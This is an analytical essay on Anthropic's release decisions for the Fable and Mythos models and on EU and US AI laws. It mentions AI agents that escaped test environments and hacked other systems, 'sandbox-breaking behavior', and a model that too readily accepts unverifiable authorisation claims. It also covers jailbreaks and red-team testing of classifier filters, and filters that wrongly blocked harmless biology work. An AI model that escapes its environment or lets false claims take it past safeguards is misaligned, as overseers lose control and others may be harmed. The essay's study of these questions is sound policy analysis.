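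Repairing security flaws might produce a larger estimate of benefits. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's project with its security partners found 10,000 critical flaws in a month. If repairs prevented an average of $10,000 in losses per flaw, the benefit would be $100 million. The true average could be much higher or close to zero, depending on how many of the flaws attackers would have found and how many the owners repaired.

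Anthropic has published more numbers about harm. For new biological weapons, Mowshowitz reports that it put the chance that a given hostile group tries to make one at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1–10%, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon, deliberately or by accident, at 5–20% per decade. Its overall estimate is 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which matches these figures if there are about ten such groups. Mowshowitz thinks even the top of the range is too low.

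Anthropic also wrote that a 1% annual chance of a disaster like COVID-19 could mean expected damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. If that means $200 billion, the disaster itself would cost $20 trillion. Anthropic thinks a new weapon could be at least ten times as damaging, so suppose it would cost $200 trillion, and that Anthropic's models raise the chance of an attack by one hundredth of its present level:

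| Anthropic's estimate | Chance per year | Expected harm per year | Harm added by Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 0.2% | $400 billion | $4 billion |
| Lowest | 0.0005% | $1 billion | $10 million |

The two benefits above total $113 million, which is more than ten times the lowest estimate of the added harm but less than 3% of the highest. Including numbers would therefore not settle whether the benefits outweigh the harm, but readers could see which assumptions the answer depends on. They could also see that "low" risks can still require very large benefits to justify them.

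### The argument from frontier status

Without numbers, the determination rests on a general argument for staying at the frontier:

1. The catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models are low.
2. Being a frontier company allows Anthropic to benefit the public.
3. The public would lose those benefits if Anthropic fell behind.
4. Anthropic is therefore justified in continuing to develop and release AI.

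The risks were probably low in February, despite the gap in the filters. By August that was harder to defend, especially for new biological weapons. In February, Anthropic wrote that its models lacked the ability to "significantly help" expert-backed teams make them. In its system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. The model still didn't reach the threshold for new weapons, which Anthropic had changed in May. Significant help is no longer enough to reach it, and a model must now be able to replace scarce human experts.

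The new threshold may be a better measure of the danger, and attackers would still have to get past the filters. But the claim that risks are low depends more than before on safeguards and less on limits to the models' capabilities, and Anthropic previously went eleven months without noticing that a safeguard wasn't working.

The August report is good evidence that being at the frontier can help the public. Nobody outside a frontier company could have found and reported the gap in the contractor filters or the mistake in training. The Next Web reports that Anthropic disclosed these failures partly so that other developers would check for the same problems, and that no competitor had published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

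Other benefits depend less on having one of the best models. A company with last year's technology could still offer discounts to non-profits, and Anthropic published Constitutional AI in 2022, before releasing a model to the public. Anthropic's information about dangerous abilities may become less useful as models improve. In the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, one participant suspected that Anthropic had weakened its policy partly because it no longer expected any test to prove a leading model safe.

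The public would lose some of these benefits, but other companies, universities and governments also do safety research, and Anthropic's researchers could continue their work elsewhere. Anthropic calls its position "hard-won, hard-to-replicate", which is probably accurate for testing safeguards on a service with millions of users but is less convincing for economic research or policy advice.

The argument also compares remaining a frontier company with ceasing to be one, although most decisions are about a single model. Suppose Anthropic's position is worth $10 billion a year to the public, and delaying a model by two months would create a 5% chance of losing that position. The expected loss from the delay is $500 million a year. If Anthropic counts the full $10 billion in each decision, almost any release will look justified.

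Anthropic's conclusion that its work passes the test would follow if the benefits were larger than all the harms, including those from speeding up other developers. But Anthropic says it doesn't know whether speeding them up is good or bad. Its conclusion is consistent with that uncertainty only if it believes that the effect is small or that the benefits would outweigh it even if it were bad, and it has not argued for either.

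Anthropic's competitors could use the same reasoning. OpenAI also publishes safety research, advises governments and supports defenders, and could argue that it needs to stay at the frontier to do so. If every leading company accepts the argument, none of them slows down, and each adds to the pressure on the others. Anthropic can reply that it does more good and less harm than whichever company would take its place, but it would need evidence about its competitors to support this.

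Anthropic wrote in February that it doesn't want to stay at the frontier "at all costs". Neither determination gives an example of something Anthropic would not accept in order to stay there.

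## Claude Fable and Claude Mythos: one model released at two levels of access

Anthropic's Risk Reports assess the company's work as a whole. In its 2026 release decisions, Anthropic considered narrower questions, such as whether hospital staff, virologists and security firms should all have the same access to a model's abilities. In April it released its most capable model only to selected organisations that defend software. By June it was offering a model of the same class to everyone, with some abilities blocked.

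### April: defenders only

Claude Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model that turned out to be exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 7 April, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that AI could now do this better than all but the most skilled people. Within a few weeks, the model had found thousands of flaws that the developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

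One of the flaws had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. Mythos Preview also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. The maintainers had fixed all of these before the announcement.

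Anthropic feared that the same ability would make cyberattacks more frequent and more destructive, and put the existing cost of cybercrime at perhaps $500 billion a year. The main benefit it named was that defenders could find and repair flaws, and write new software with fewer of them. It gave access to Mythos Preview to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also offered up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. It did not plan to release the model to the public, though it hoped to release models of this class once it had filters that could block the most dangerous outputs.

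The case for this choice depends on timing. An attacker needs only one exploitable flaw, while defenders have to fix them all and get people to install the fixes. If both sides get the model on the same day, the attackers will probably be ready first. *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026), an independent developer's reaction on the day of the announcement, accepted that the industry needed time to prepare.

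But the decision also withheld the model's other abilities. Mythos Preview was the best model yet at a range of programming tasks, and a company that wanted it only to modernise old code couldn't have it, because other people might use it to break into computers. The lost benefit may have been large. After testing the successor model, the payments company Stripe reported that the model had made a change across 50 million lines of code in a day, which would have taken a team more than two months by hand.

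### June: one model, two products

Until 9 June, Anthropic had treated the model as a single thing to release or withhold. That day, it launched Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of defenders and infrastructure companies. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable has filters that Mythos partly lacks.

The filters are separate AI systems, called classifiers, that check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. When a classifier detects such a request or attempt, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told about the switch. Anthropic calls this a fallback and said it happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

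With two levels of access, the developer can decide which users should have each dangerous ability by weighing the benefits and risks for each group. Suppose the ability to build a working attack, which security teams use to test their own systems, would bring $200 million in benefits and $500 million in harm if everyone had it. Releasing it to everyone would cause a net loss of $300 million, and blocking it for everyone would gain nothing. If security teams that pass vetting account for $150 million of the benefit, and vetting prevents 95% of the harm, releasing it only to them would bring a net benefit of $125 million ($150 million minus $25 million in remaining harm). Legitimate users who don't qualify, such as students and very small firms, would lose the other $50 million in benefits.

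This works only if Fable's filters hold, because anyone who gets past all of them has Mythos. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later it described Fable's safeguards as robust enough. This may be partly because Anthropic had settled for strong but imprecise filters. It said it had tuned them to be cautious so that it could release the model sooner.

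There was some evidence that the filters were strong. People offered rewards for finding weaknesses spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the filters on almost any request. An outside tester tried single requests for help with cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known tricks, and Fable complied with none. However, the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short test. Anthropic thought it was probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks, and aimed to make them slow and expensive enough that it could catch the people using them.

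Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models under export-control rules, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. The reason was a jailbreak. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the models returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The 1,000 hours of testing had therefore missed a jailbreak that the government considered serious. Because Anthropic hosts the model, it could withdraw access and repair the filter within three weeks.

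### August: the cost of blocking biology

A filter produces a false positive when it blocks a request it was meant to allow, such as a question about a blood test, and a false negative when it allows a request it was meant to block, such as a disguised question about making a pathogen more contagious. Making a given filter stricter usually reduces false negatives but increases false positives, so reducing both requires a better filter.

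Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it had found that the model could give someone developing a biological weapon help that they could not get anywhere else. Dangerous and useful work can look alike. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, which require scientists to grow the pathogen they want to prevent. The company expected many false positives but thought this was better than delaying Fable for everyone by weeks or months to wait for a more precise filter.

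Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that harmless requests had set off the filters and that some sessions had stopped mid-task. Such an interruption can be worse for the user than a single blocked answer, because they may have to redo the work or finish it with a weaker model.

In early August, Anthropic replaced the classifier. It rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, describing harmless uses in much more detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. It then trained the new version on data produced from these rules. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%.

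| Now mostly allowed | Still redirected to an Opus model |
|---|---|
| Interpreting laboratory results | Virology |
| Understanding symptoms | Toxicology |
| Learning biology | Molecular design |
| More of the clinical questions that health workers ask | Professional drug development |

The evidence for the change is stronger on benefits than on risks. The 85% figure measures how much less often the filter interrupts people. It doesn't measure risk, since switching the filter off would have cut interruptions by 100%. Judging the risk requires knowing how many more harmful requests the new filter misses. Anthropic wrote only that it had verified that the filter would "still generally trigger" for harmful and research-level content.

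Suppose, as a rough illustration, that the old filter sent 100,000 harmless biology questions a day to Opus, and that an answer from Fable would have been worth 20 cents more to each user. The filter then cost users $20,000 a day, and cutting the fallbacks by 85% saves $17,000 a day, or about $6.2 million a year. If a pandemic as bad as COVID-19 costs $20 trillion, as in the earlier calculation, the change is worth making only if it raises the yearly chance of such a pandemic by less than about one in three million.

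Nobody can measure such a small change in risk, but Anthropic's decision still looks reasonable because of the kind of questions it unblocked. An explanation of a blood test is useful to a patient and almost useless to someone making a weapon, so allowing a large number of such questions may add almost no risk. The same reasoning wouldn't support unblocking virology questions.

### Who bears the cost of the filters

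The figure of 5% of sessions is an average over all users, but fallbacks are concentrated in a few professions. A programmer might use Fable for weeks without a fallback. Anthropic advises professional biologists and drug developers not to rely on Fable models for now, because so many of their requests would go to Opus.

Scientists who have access only to Fable could miss a substantial benefit. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a test in which Mythos 5.1, the September version, designed proteins that bind to targets in the body, an early step in developing many drugs. Nearly half of the designs worked across 12 targets, compared with a typical 10–15% in the field. A laboratory that needs ten working designs would have to test about 20 of the model's proposals, compared with 67 to 100 at the usual rate. Anthropic uses this result to show how much its models could benefit science,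 but scientists can't get this benefit from Fable and must pass Anthropic's vetting to use Mythos.

Anthropic's statistics on false positives leave out most of this loss. Anthropic counts a blocked request as a false positive only if the filter was not meant to block it. The filter is meant to block virology, so redirecting a vaccine researcher's question counts as a success. A full account of a safeguard's downsides would include both the harmless requests it blocks by mistake and the useful ones it blocks on purpose.

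The apparent size of the loss also depends on the baseline. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz replied to complaints about the filters that the alternative to Fable was Opus, not Mythos, so someone sent back to Opus 5% of the time would otherwise have used it all the time. He is right that Fable left almost no one worse off, since Opus remained available. This justifies releasing Fable with broad filters rather than not releasing it, but it doesn't show that the filters needed to be so broad. Showing that would require a comparison with a narrower filter, and the August change suggests that one was possible within two months.

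### September to November: looser filters on a stronger model

On 1 September, Anthropic replaced both products with version 5.1. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), everyone could now use Fable to look for flaws in source code. Turning those flaws into attacks was still blocked, as was penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to test its security. Anthropic expected users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to see about 60% fewer interruptions from the cyber filters. Part of this expected reduction came from allowing a new kind of request, which is little evidence of how well the filters distinguish attackers from defenders.

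Finding flaws was half of the ability that led Anthropic to keep Mythos Preview private in April. Anthropic presented the change as help for people who secure software, but the marginal risk had also fallen, because four days earlier Z.AI had published the weights of GLM-5.3, which was about as good as Mythos 5 at finding known flaws but much worse at building attacks. The limit Anthropic set in September closely matches that difference, whether or not the difference was the reason for it.

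Fable 5.1 was better at cyber tasks than its predecessor, so Anthropic widened the safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that the filter blocks in case some are harmful. A stronger model can therefore lose more of its benefits to safeguards, unless the filters improve as quickly as the model does.

Anthropic had by then added another way to use Mythos. In Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), it argued in August that most of the danger comes from letting users instruct the model directly. Its Claude Security product instead runs Mythos on a customer's own code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. The customer has no way to ask for an attack. In October, it also opened Mythos to applications from security teams, with three levels of access. Together, these made four ways to use the abilities of one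 model:

| User | Cybersecurity | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with Fable 5.1 | Can search source code for flaws, but not build attacks | Can ask about health and basic biology, but not most research topics |
| Vetted security teams, with Mythos 5.1 | Looser filters, depending on the level of access | No extra access |
| Vetted life scientists, with Mythos 5.1 | No extra access | Filters designed for professional research |
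| Business customers of Claude Security | Get flaws and repairs for their own code | Not covered |

Vetting has to be the main safeguard against misuse by the two groups with direct access to Mythos. The system card reports that Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5. A dishonest employee at an approved company might therefore get help just by claiming that a client had agreed to an attack.

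Version 5.2 followed on 9 November, again at two levels of access, as Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains. Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests and that Anthropic considered its safeguards as strong as before.

In a biological risk exercise described in the system card for version 5.2, teams worked with the model for up to 16 hours. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5. No team's plan scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. A vaccine researcher or a weapon maker could save this time, which is a reason to give scientists access and also to vet them. Mowshowitz (2026), who quotes these results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*,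 agreed that the model had not reached the higher threshold for biological weapons, but wanted Anthropic to specify what result would have reached it.

Meanwhile, the Opus models had become much stronger. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives these scores:

| Test | Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5.5, safeguards off | Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack scenarios | 61.7% | 67.6% | 76.3% |
| Rediscovering known flaws | 78.3% | 81.3% | 89.6% |
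| Designing proteins that bind to a target | 79.1% | 82.6% | 85.1% |

With its safeguards off, Opus 5.5 beat September's restricted model on all three tests. Sending dangerous requests to Opus was a good safeguard in June because Opus was much less capable then. Now that Opus is this strong, the safety of this fallback depends more on whether Opus's own filters also catch them.

### What defenders have achieved so far

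By early June, the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, which is the best evidence of benefit in this case. But Anthropic wrote that checking the flaws, reporting them to the people responsible and repairing them was now the slow part. Until they are repaired, a list of them would also be valuable to anyone who stole it.

Less is known about misuse. Anthropic's June announcement reported how the filters did in tests, but not how many real attackers they stopped. To help it detect attacks spread over many requests, Anthropic also began keeping records of all use of these models for 30 days. This reduced privacy, and some business customers disliked it enough that the company developed an alternative. The jailbreak behind the June suspension is the clearest known failure of the filters, but Poireault's report doesn't establish that anyone used it to cause harm.

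### Who decides who counts as a defender

Choosing which users get which abilities gives the developer a lot of power. A bank with access to Mythos Preview can find its security flaws months before a competitor without it. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to the model, and that OpenAI was similarly vetting security researchers for its own models.

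Anthropic seems to accept part of the objection. In April it wrote that an independent body might be ideal for running large projects of this kind in the medium term, and it has since let security teams apply instead of waiting for an invitation. It also consults the US government about expanding access, which makes the decision less private but no more neutral. At launch, Mythos 5.1 was available only to American organisations, although people everywhere depend on software that attackers could target. Published criteria, figures on refusals and a way to appeal would help, whoever makes the decision.

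Another complaint is that vetting favours large organisations. The Manila Times' *Anthropic expands access to powerful Mythos AI model* (2026) reported that the first partners were mostly American companies, including some of the biggest in technology. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to Claude through their cloud services, so the benefits to the public were hard to separate from the benefits to Anthropic's business partners.

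Fixing widely used software also protects organisations that don't have Mythos. When Microsoft repairs Windows, a village school that uses Windows is safer too. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the partners it added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, so starting with them probably protected the most people per partner. But this doesn't help a small hospital whose weak point is its own badly configured network. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations to need the most advanced cyber tools, and only about 200 had Mythos in June, at most one in a thousand. Claude Security reaches more of them, but only customers on the Enterprise plan. In August, Anthropic also promised $35 million in credits for securing open-source software.

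Critics can also argue that restricting a model achieves little if others soon match it. On 2 June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within six to twelve months. That estimate was too long for the ability to find flaws, since anyone could download GLM-5.3 less than three months later.

The April decision was meant to give the partners a head start, which weakens this objection. They had Mythos Preview for about 20 weeks before Z.AI released the weights of GLM-5.3, whereas Z.AI gave its own security partners two weeks. Such a restriction should end for each ability once attackers can get that ability elsewhere, and in September Anthropic did allow flaw-finding while continuing to block the building of attacks.

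Biology is a harder case because a head start helps less there. Vetted scientists could use the time to develop vaccines and treatments, but that takes months or years even when it goes well. If an open-weight model with similar biological abilities appears before they finish, the world might still not be ready for the danger.

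## What European and American AI laws ask developers to justify

Anthropic decided largely by itself who could use Fable and Mythos, and with which filters. Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York now require developers to document some of the reasoning behind such releases. The documents have to cover the risks, but developers don't have to show that a release's benefits justify those risks.

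### The Model Report in the EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced abilities. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers can meet their duties by following a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must prove compliance in other ways, which according to Georgetown University's CSET brings more administration and less legal certainty.

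The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers models with systemic risk. Its drafters assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet its requirements. A signatory must assess at least four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and the manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. It must also look for other risks, such as threats to public health or fundamental rights. The list is broader than the one for Anthropic's Risk Reports, which can leave out cyberattacks.

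The developer explains its decision in a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report has to contain:

- **A description of the model.** This covers its abilities, how the developer built it, how people are expected to use it, and which requests it should refuse.
- **Reasons for proceeding.** The developer justifies in detail why the systemic risks are acceptable, lists the conditions under which this would no longer hold, and describes how it made the decision.
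- **Evidence.** This includes risk estimates, test results and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test.
- **Safeguards.** The developer describes each one and its limitations.
- **Outside reports.** It attaches any available reports from independent testers, or explains why it used none.
- **What comes next.** It outlines how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, and reports any advance that could change the risks from AI more widely.

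The reasons for proceeding are the nearest equivalent of a risk-benefit determination. They depend on criteria that the developer sets in a separate document, its Safety and Security Framework. For each of the four named risks, the developer defines measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. The developer also outlines the safeguards each tier would require and explains why a model that meets these criteria poses an acceptable risk.

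When the developer applies the criteria, the Code requires it to leave an "appropriate" safety margin, but doesn't specify the size. The margin has to account for the possibility that the model will improve after the assessment, that the tests missed some of its abilities, or that users will get around the safeguards. Suppose a tier starts at 50% on a test of laboratory skills, and a new model scores 42%. If earlier tests missed up to five points of ability, and better tools could add another six after release, the true figure could reach 53%, so the developer should treat the model as having reached the tier. With these allowances, only a model that scored below 39% would clearly be under it.

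A justification can also lapse. The developer must update the report if one of the conditions it lists occurs, if the model gains new abilities, or if people start using it differently. A serious incident or near miss involving a similar model also requires an update, even if that model is a competitor's and the developer's own model has caused no trouble. But the developer has no duty to reconsider if its model's benefits shrink, for example because a safer model can now do the same work equally well, since the justification never depended on those benefits.

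The developer must give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days late, provided the developer promptly sends its reasons for proceeding. The developer must normally update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months.

The Office therefore doesn't approve models in advance, unlike the FDA with medical devices. If a model is hosted, the Office can still read the report and demand changes after the launch. This works badly for open-weight models, since people may have downloaded thousands of copies before the Office finishes its review.

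### Whether benefits can make a risk acceptable

Under the Code's Measure 4.2, developers will proceed only "if the systemic risks stemming from the model are determined to be acceptable". The Code doesn't define "acceptable", so a developer might argue that a risk is acceptable because of the model's expected benefits.

The rest of the text makes this argument difficult. The tiers are based on what a model can do, and may also reflect how it tends to behave and how large the risk is. The developer has to base its decision on at least the information from its risk assessment. This wording allows other evidence but doesn't mention benefits. The preamble also requires readers to interpret every commitment "in light of the objective to assess and mitigate systemic risks". The text doesn't expressly forbid a developer from citing a possible cancer cure to justify a biological risk, but the more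 natural reading is that the cure wouldn't count.

The Code mentions beneficial abilities in its preamble. It encourages developers to find precise safeguards, such as ones that reduce biological risks without "unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities". Anthropic faced this problem with Fable's first biology filter. A developer that blocked all biology questions could still satisfy the acceptance rule, however much useful work it prevented.

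Benefits to defenders can count indirectly, because the Code lists the balance between attack and defence among the sources of risk. A model that helps people secure their software might therefore pose a lower cyber risk. Helping doctors or teachers would not lower the risk, and the same is true in the framework by Tse and colleagues.

The Code takes more account of other models. Its security rules don't apply to a model that is less capable than one already available for download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. A developer also has fewer duties if its model is no more dangerous than a suitable "safe reference model". That can be a model released before the Code, unless there are reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. An older model can therefore become part of the baseline without having gone through the Code's full assessment.

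Companies will probably write their frameworks around the questions they have to answer. METR (2025) published a free template based on the Code, with sections on risk assessment, safeguards, testing and responsibility, but no main heading on benefits.

### The Model Documentation Form

The Code has a separate chapter on transparency, which applies to all general-purpose models except free and open-source ones without systemic risk. The European Commission's *Transparency Chapter* includes a Model Documentation Form, which developers can fill in when they put a model on the market. They must then keep the form up to date and store old versions for ten years.

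Developers use the form to describe a model and the Model Report to argue for releasing it. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists the form's contents as licensing, technical specifications, intended uses, training methods, data, and the energy and computing power used. Intended uses come closest to benefits, but a developer can write "medical research" there without showing that the model is any good at it.

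The two documents also have different readers. Companies that build products on the model receive part of the form, and the AI Office receives its part only on request. The Office always receives the Model Report, but the public gets at most a summary, and only where publishing it is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

### California and New York

California's law, SB 53, came into force in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and a law in Illinois follow in January 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The laws in California and New York apply to models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. Most of their duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

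A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model. The report must list the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. They can put all of this in a system card.

California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. New York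 uses the same definition.

| | EU Code of Practice | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public sees | A summary of the Model Report, in some cases | A transparency report | A transparency report |
| What stops a release | A risk that is unacceptable under the developer's own criteria | Only the developer's own framework | Only the developer's own framework |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours |
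| Where benefits appear | In the preamble, on the choice of safeguards | In the legislature's findings | In the legislature's findings |

Neither state sets a level of risk above which a model must stay off the market. Large developers must write, publish and follow a framework. This could turn a company's voluntary limits into legal ones, though it would not make vague limits more precise. Neither law requires companies to include a duty to weigh benefits against risks, but if a company did include one, that duty might become enforceable too.

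The definition of catastrophic risk does include a baseline. It excludes the risk from information that is already public in a similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer can discount a danger because the same instructions are in a textbook, but not because a competitor's chatbot gives them. This prevents each release from becoming part of the baseline for the next, at least for information. OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021 has a similar effect.

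Both laws list AI's benefits at the start. California's legislature expected advances in medicine, wildfire forecasting and climate science, and declared that government measures "should balance the technology's benefits and the potential for material risks". This sentence concerns how to govern AI and places no duty on developers. New York's amended act, set out in the State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats most of the list but omits the sentence about balancing.

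An early version of New York's RAISE Act, published by the State Senate, would have barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". New York later dropped this ban, but it was still in the bill that legislators passed in June 2025 (Willkie, *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act to establish reporting requirements*, 2025).

The word "unreasonable" might have made benefits relevant under the law. The FDA, for example, treats a risk as unreasonable only if no reasonable patients would accept it for the benefit. A New York court deciding whether a risk was unreasonable might have considered what people gained from the model. Or it might have decided that imposing such a risk on strangers was unreasonable whatever the gain.

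No court will answer that question now, because the final bill left out the ban. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). She and the bill's sponsor then agreed on a compromise that used much of California's text. The early version had also included yearly independent audits and fines of up to $30 million.

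Some of the changes made the act broader. The early version set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damages. The casualty threshold is now about half as high. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that the final version also dropped a requirement that the harm be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did. That change matters for rare catastrophes because they are, by definition, improbable.

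### Models that stay inside the company

Under both states' laws, a model counts as deployed only when its developer makes it available to someone else, so a model used only internally needs no transparency report. But large developers must explain in their frameworks how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also describe how they review their safeguards before extensive internal use.

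Every three months, large developers send the state a confidential summary of any assessments of this risk. A developer in California can choose another reasonable schedule, but one in New York needs the regulator's agreement. For a model such as Anthropic's Model 2, these summaries might be the only account of the risk that a state receives.

The European acceptance rule explicitly covers a developer's own use of its model, so a signatory shouldn't keep using a model whose risks it finds unacceptable. But the Model Report is due only when the model goes on the market. The AI Office might learn of an internal model earlier from the report on a released model, because that report must describe how more advanced models may differ from the released one.

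New York's early bill had the strictest rule for internal models. It counted a developer's own use as deployment, except for purposes such as training and testing, so the ban would have applied to some models that nobody outside the company could use. The public gets little direct benefit from such models, so an account of what it does gain would be especially useful, but none of these rules requires developers to give one.

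### NIST's draft standard

NIST's draft templates for documenting AI models have no field for benefits, except an optional one for the people a model might benefit or affect. Another optional field, for post-deployment reports, could hold evidence of benefits, such as user feedback, but that evidence would come only after the release decision.

Developers could add the missing field themselves. Amironesei and Dunietz allow extra main fields in any document and let anyone write a "profile", an extended version of the templates for a particular purpose. A group of hospitals could write a profile that requires a comparison of benefits and risks, and a developer that used it would still conform to the standard.

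The draft is voluntary and at an early stage. NIST plans to revise it and then submit it to the American committee that helps write international AI standards, so the final version may be quite different.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The European rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers of models released before the rules took effect have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can now demand information, evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines. According to The Next Web, the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

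In early December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked into other systems. The Next Web reported that some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers such testing. These cases concern accidents during testing, so they may not settle what counts as an acceptable risk in a release.

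In California, the attorney general can seek civil penalties from developers that break the law (Morrison Foerster, 2025). New York is still preparing to enforce its RAISE Act. Governor Hochul announced the first full-time employee of the state's new AI oversight office in September (Spangler, 2026). The state attorney general set up an enforcement unit on 17 November (EconoTimes, 2026), and large developers have to register by 1 January. The fines are $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, which are very small amounts for a company with billions in revenue.

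Both state laws may change. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) warns that they could be prime targets for the Trump administration, which has told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws it considers too burdensome. New York's rules could also become stricter, because the state's regulator has broad power to add to them.

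### Should the law require an account of benefits?

Developers have much less reason to publish evidence that a model could help someone make a weapon than to publicise its useful capabilities, so the law needs to require them to disclose that evidence. They could easily use a compulsory benefits section as advertising.

A limit based on risk is also easier to enforce. A regulator can check whether a model reached a tier and whether the promised safeguards were working, but it would struggle to check a claim that a model will speed up medical research by 5%. If benefits could excuse a risk, a company under investigation could always raise its estimate of the benefits, and the regulator would have to disprove it.

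Legislators can also weigh benefits when they write the law, so that developers don't have to do so for each model. California seems to have done this with SB 53, which Brookings describes as a way to build up evidence for later regulation "without freezing a technology" of great economic and scientific importance. On this reading, benefits help explain why the law requires reports and doesn't ban any models. But this judgement was about AI as a whole, so it can't show whether a particular release is worth its risks.

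Companies have a motive to claim benefits, but not to measure them against a baseline or to admit that most of the gains go to their own shareholders. The California and New York AI laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, but they have no matching rule for statements about benefits. If developers had to report benefits under a similar rule, they might make fewer claims and support them better.

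Proportionality is another reason to consider benefits. The European Code ties the depth of an assessment to the size of the risk, and California's legislature wanted developers to take care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". Neither weighs the risk against the benefits, so a model that helps doctors diagnose cancer has to meet the same standard as an equally risky one that writes advertising slogans. European law on medical devices, by contrast, does weigh risks against benefits.

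The strongest reason is that a limit can't show which release option is best. Suppose a regulator accepts up to $50 million in expected harm a year, and a developer is considering three ways to release a model:

| Release option | Expected benefit | Expected harm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted users only | $40 million | $1 million | $39 million |
| Hosted service with safeguards | $100 million | $10 million | $90 million |
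| Downloadable weights | $120 million | $45 million | $75 million |

All three options pass, so the developer can publish the weights without explaining why an extra $20 million in benefits is worth an extra $35 million in harm. A regulator that looked only at risk might make the opposite mistake and push for vetted access, which would give up $60 million in benefits to avoid $9 million in harm. Real estimates would be much less precise, but even a rough comparison would show that the developer had considered the hosted service and rejected it.

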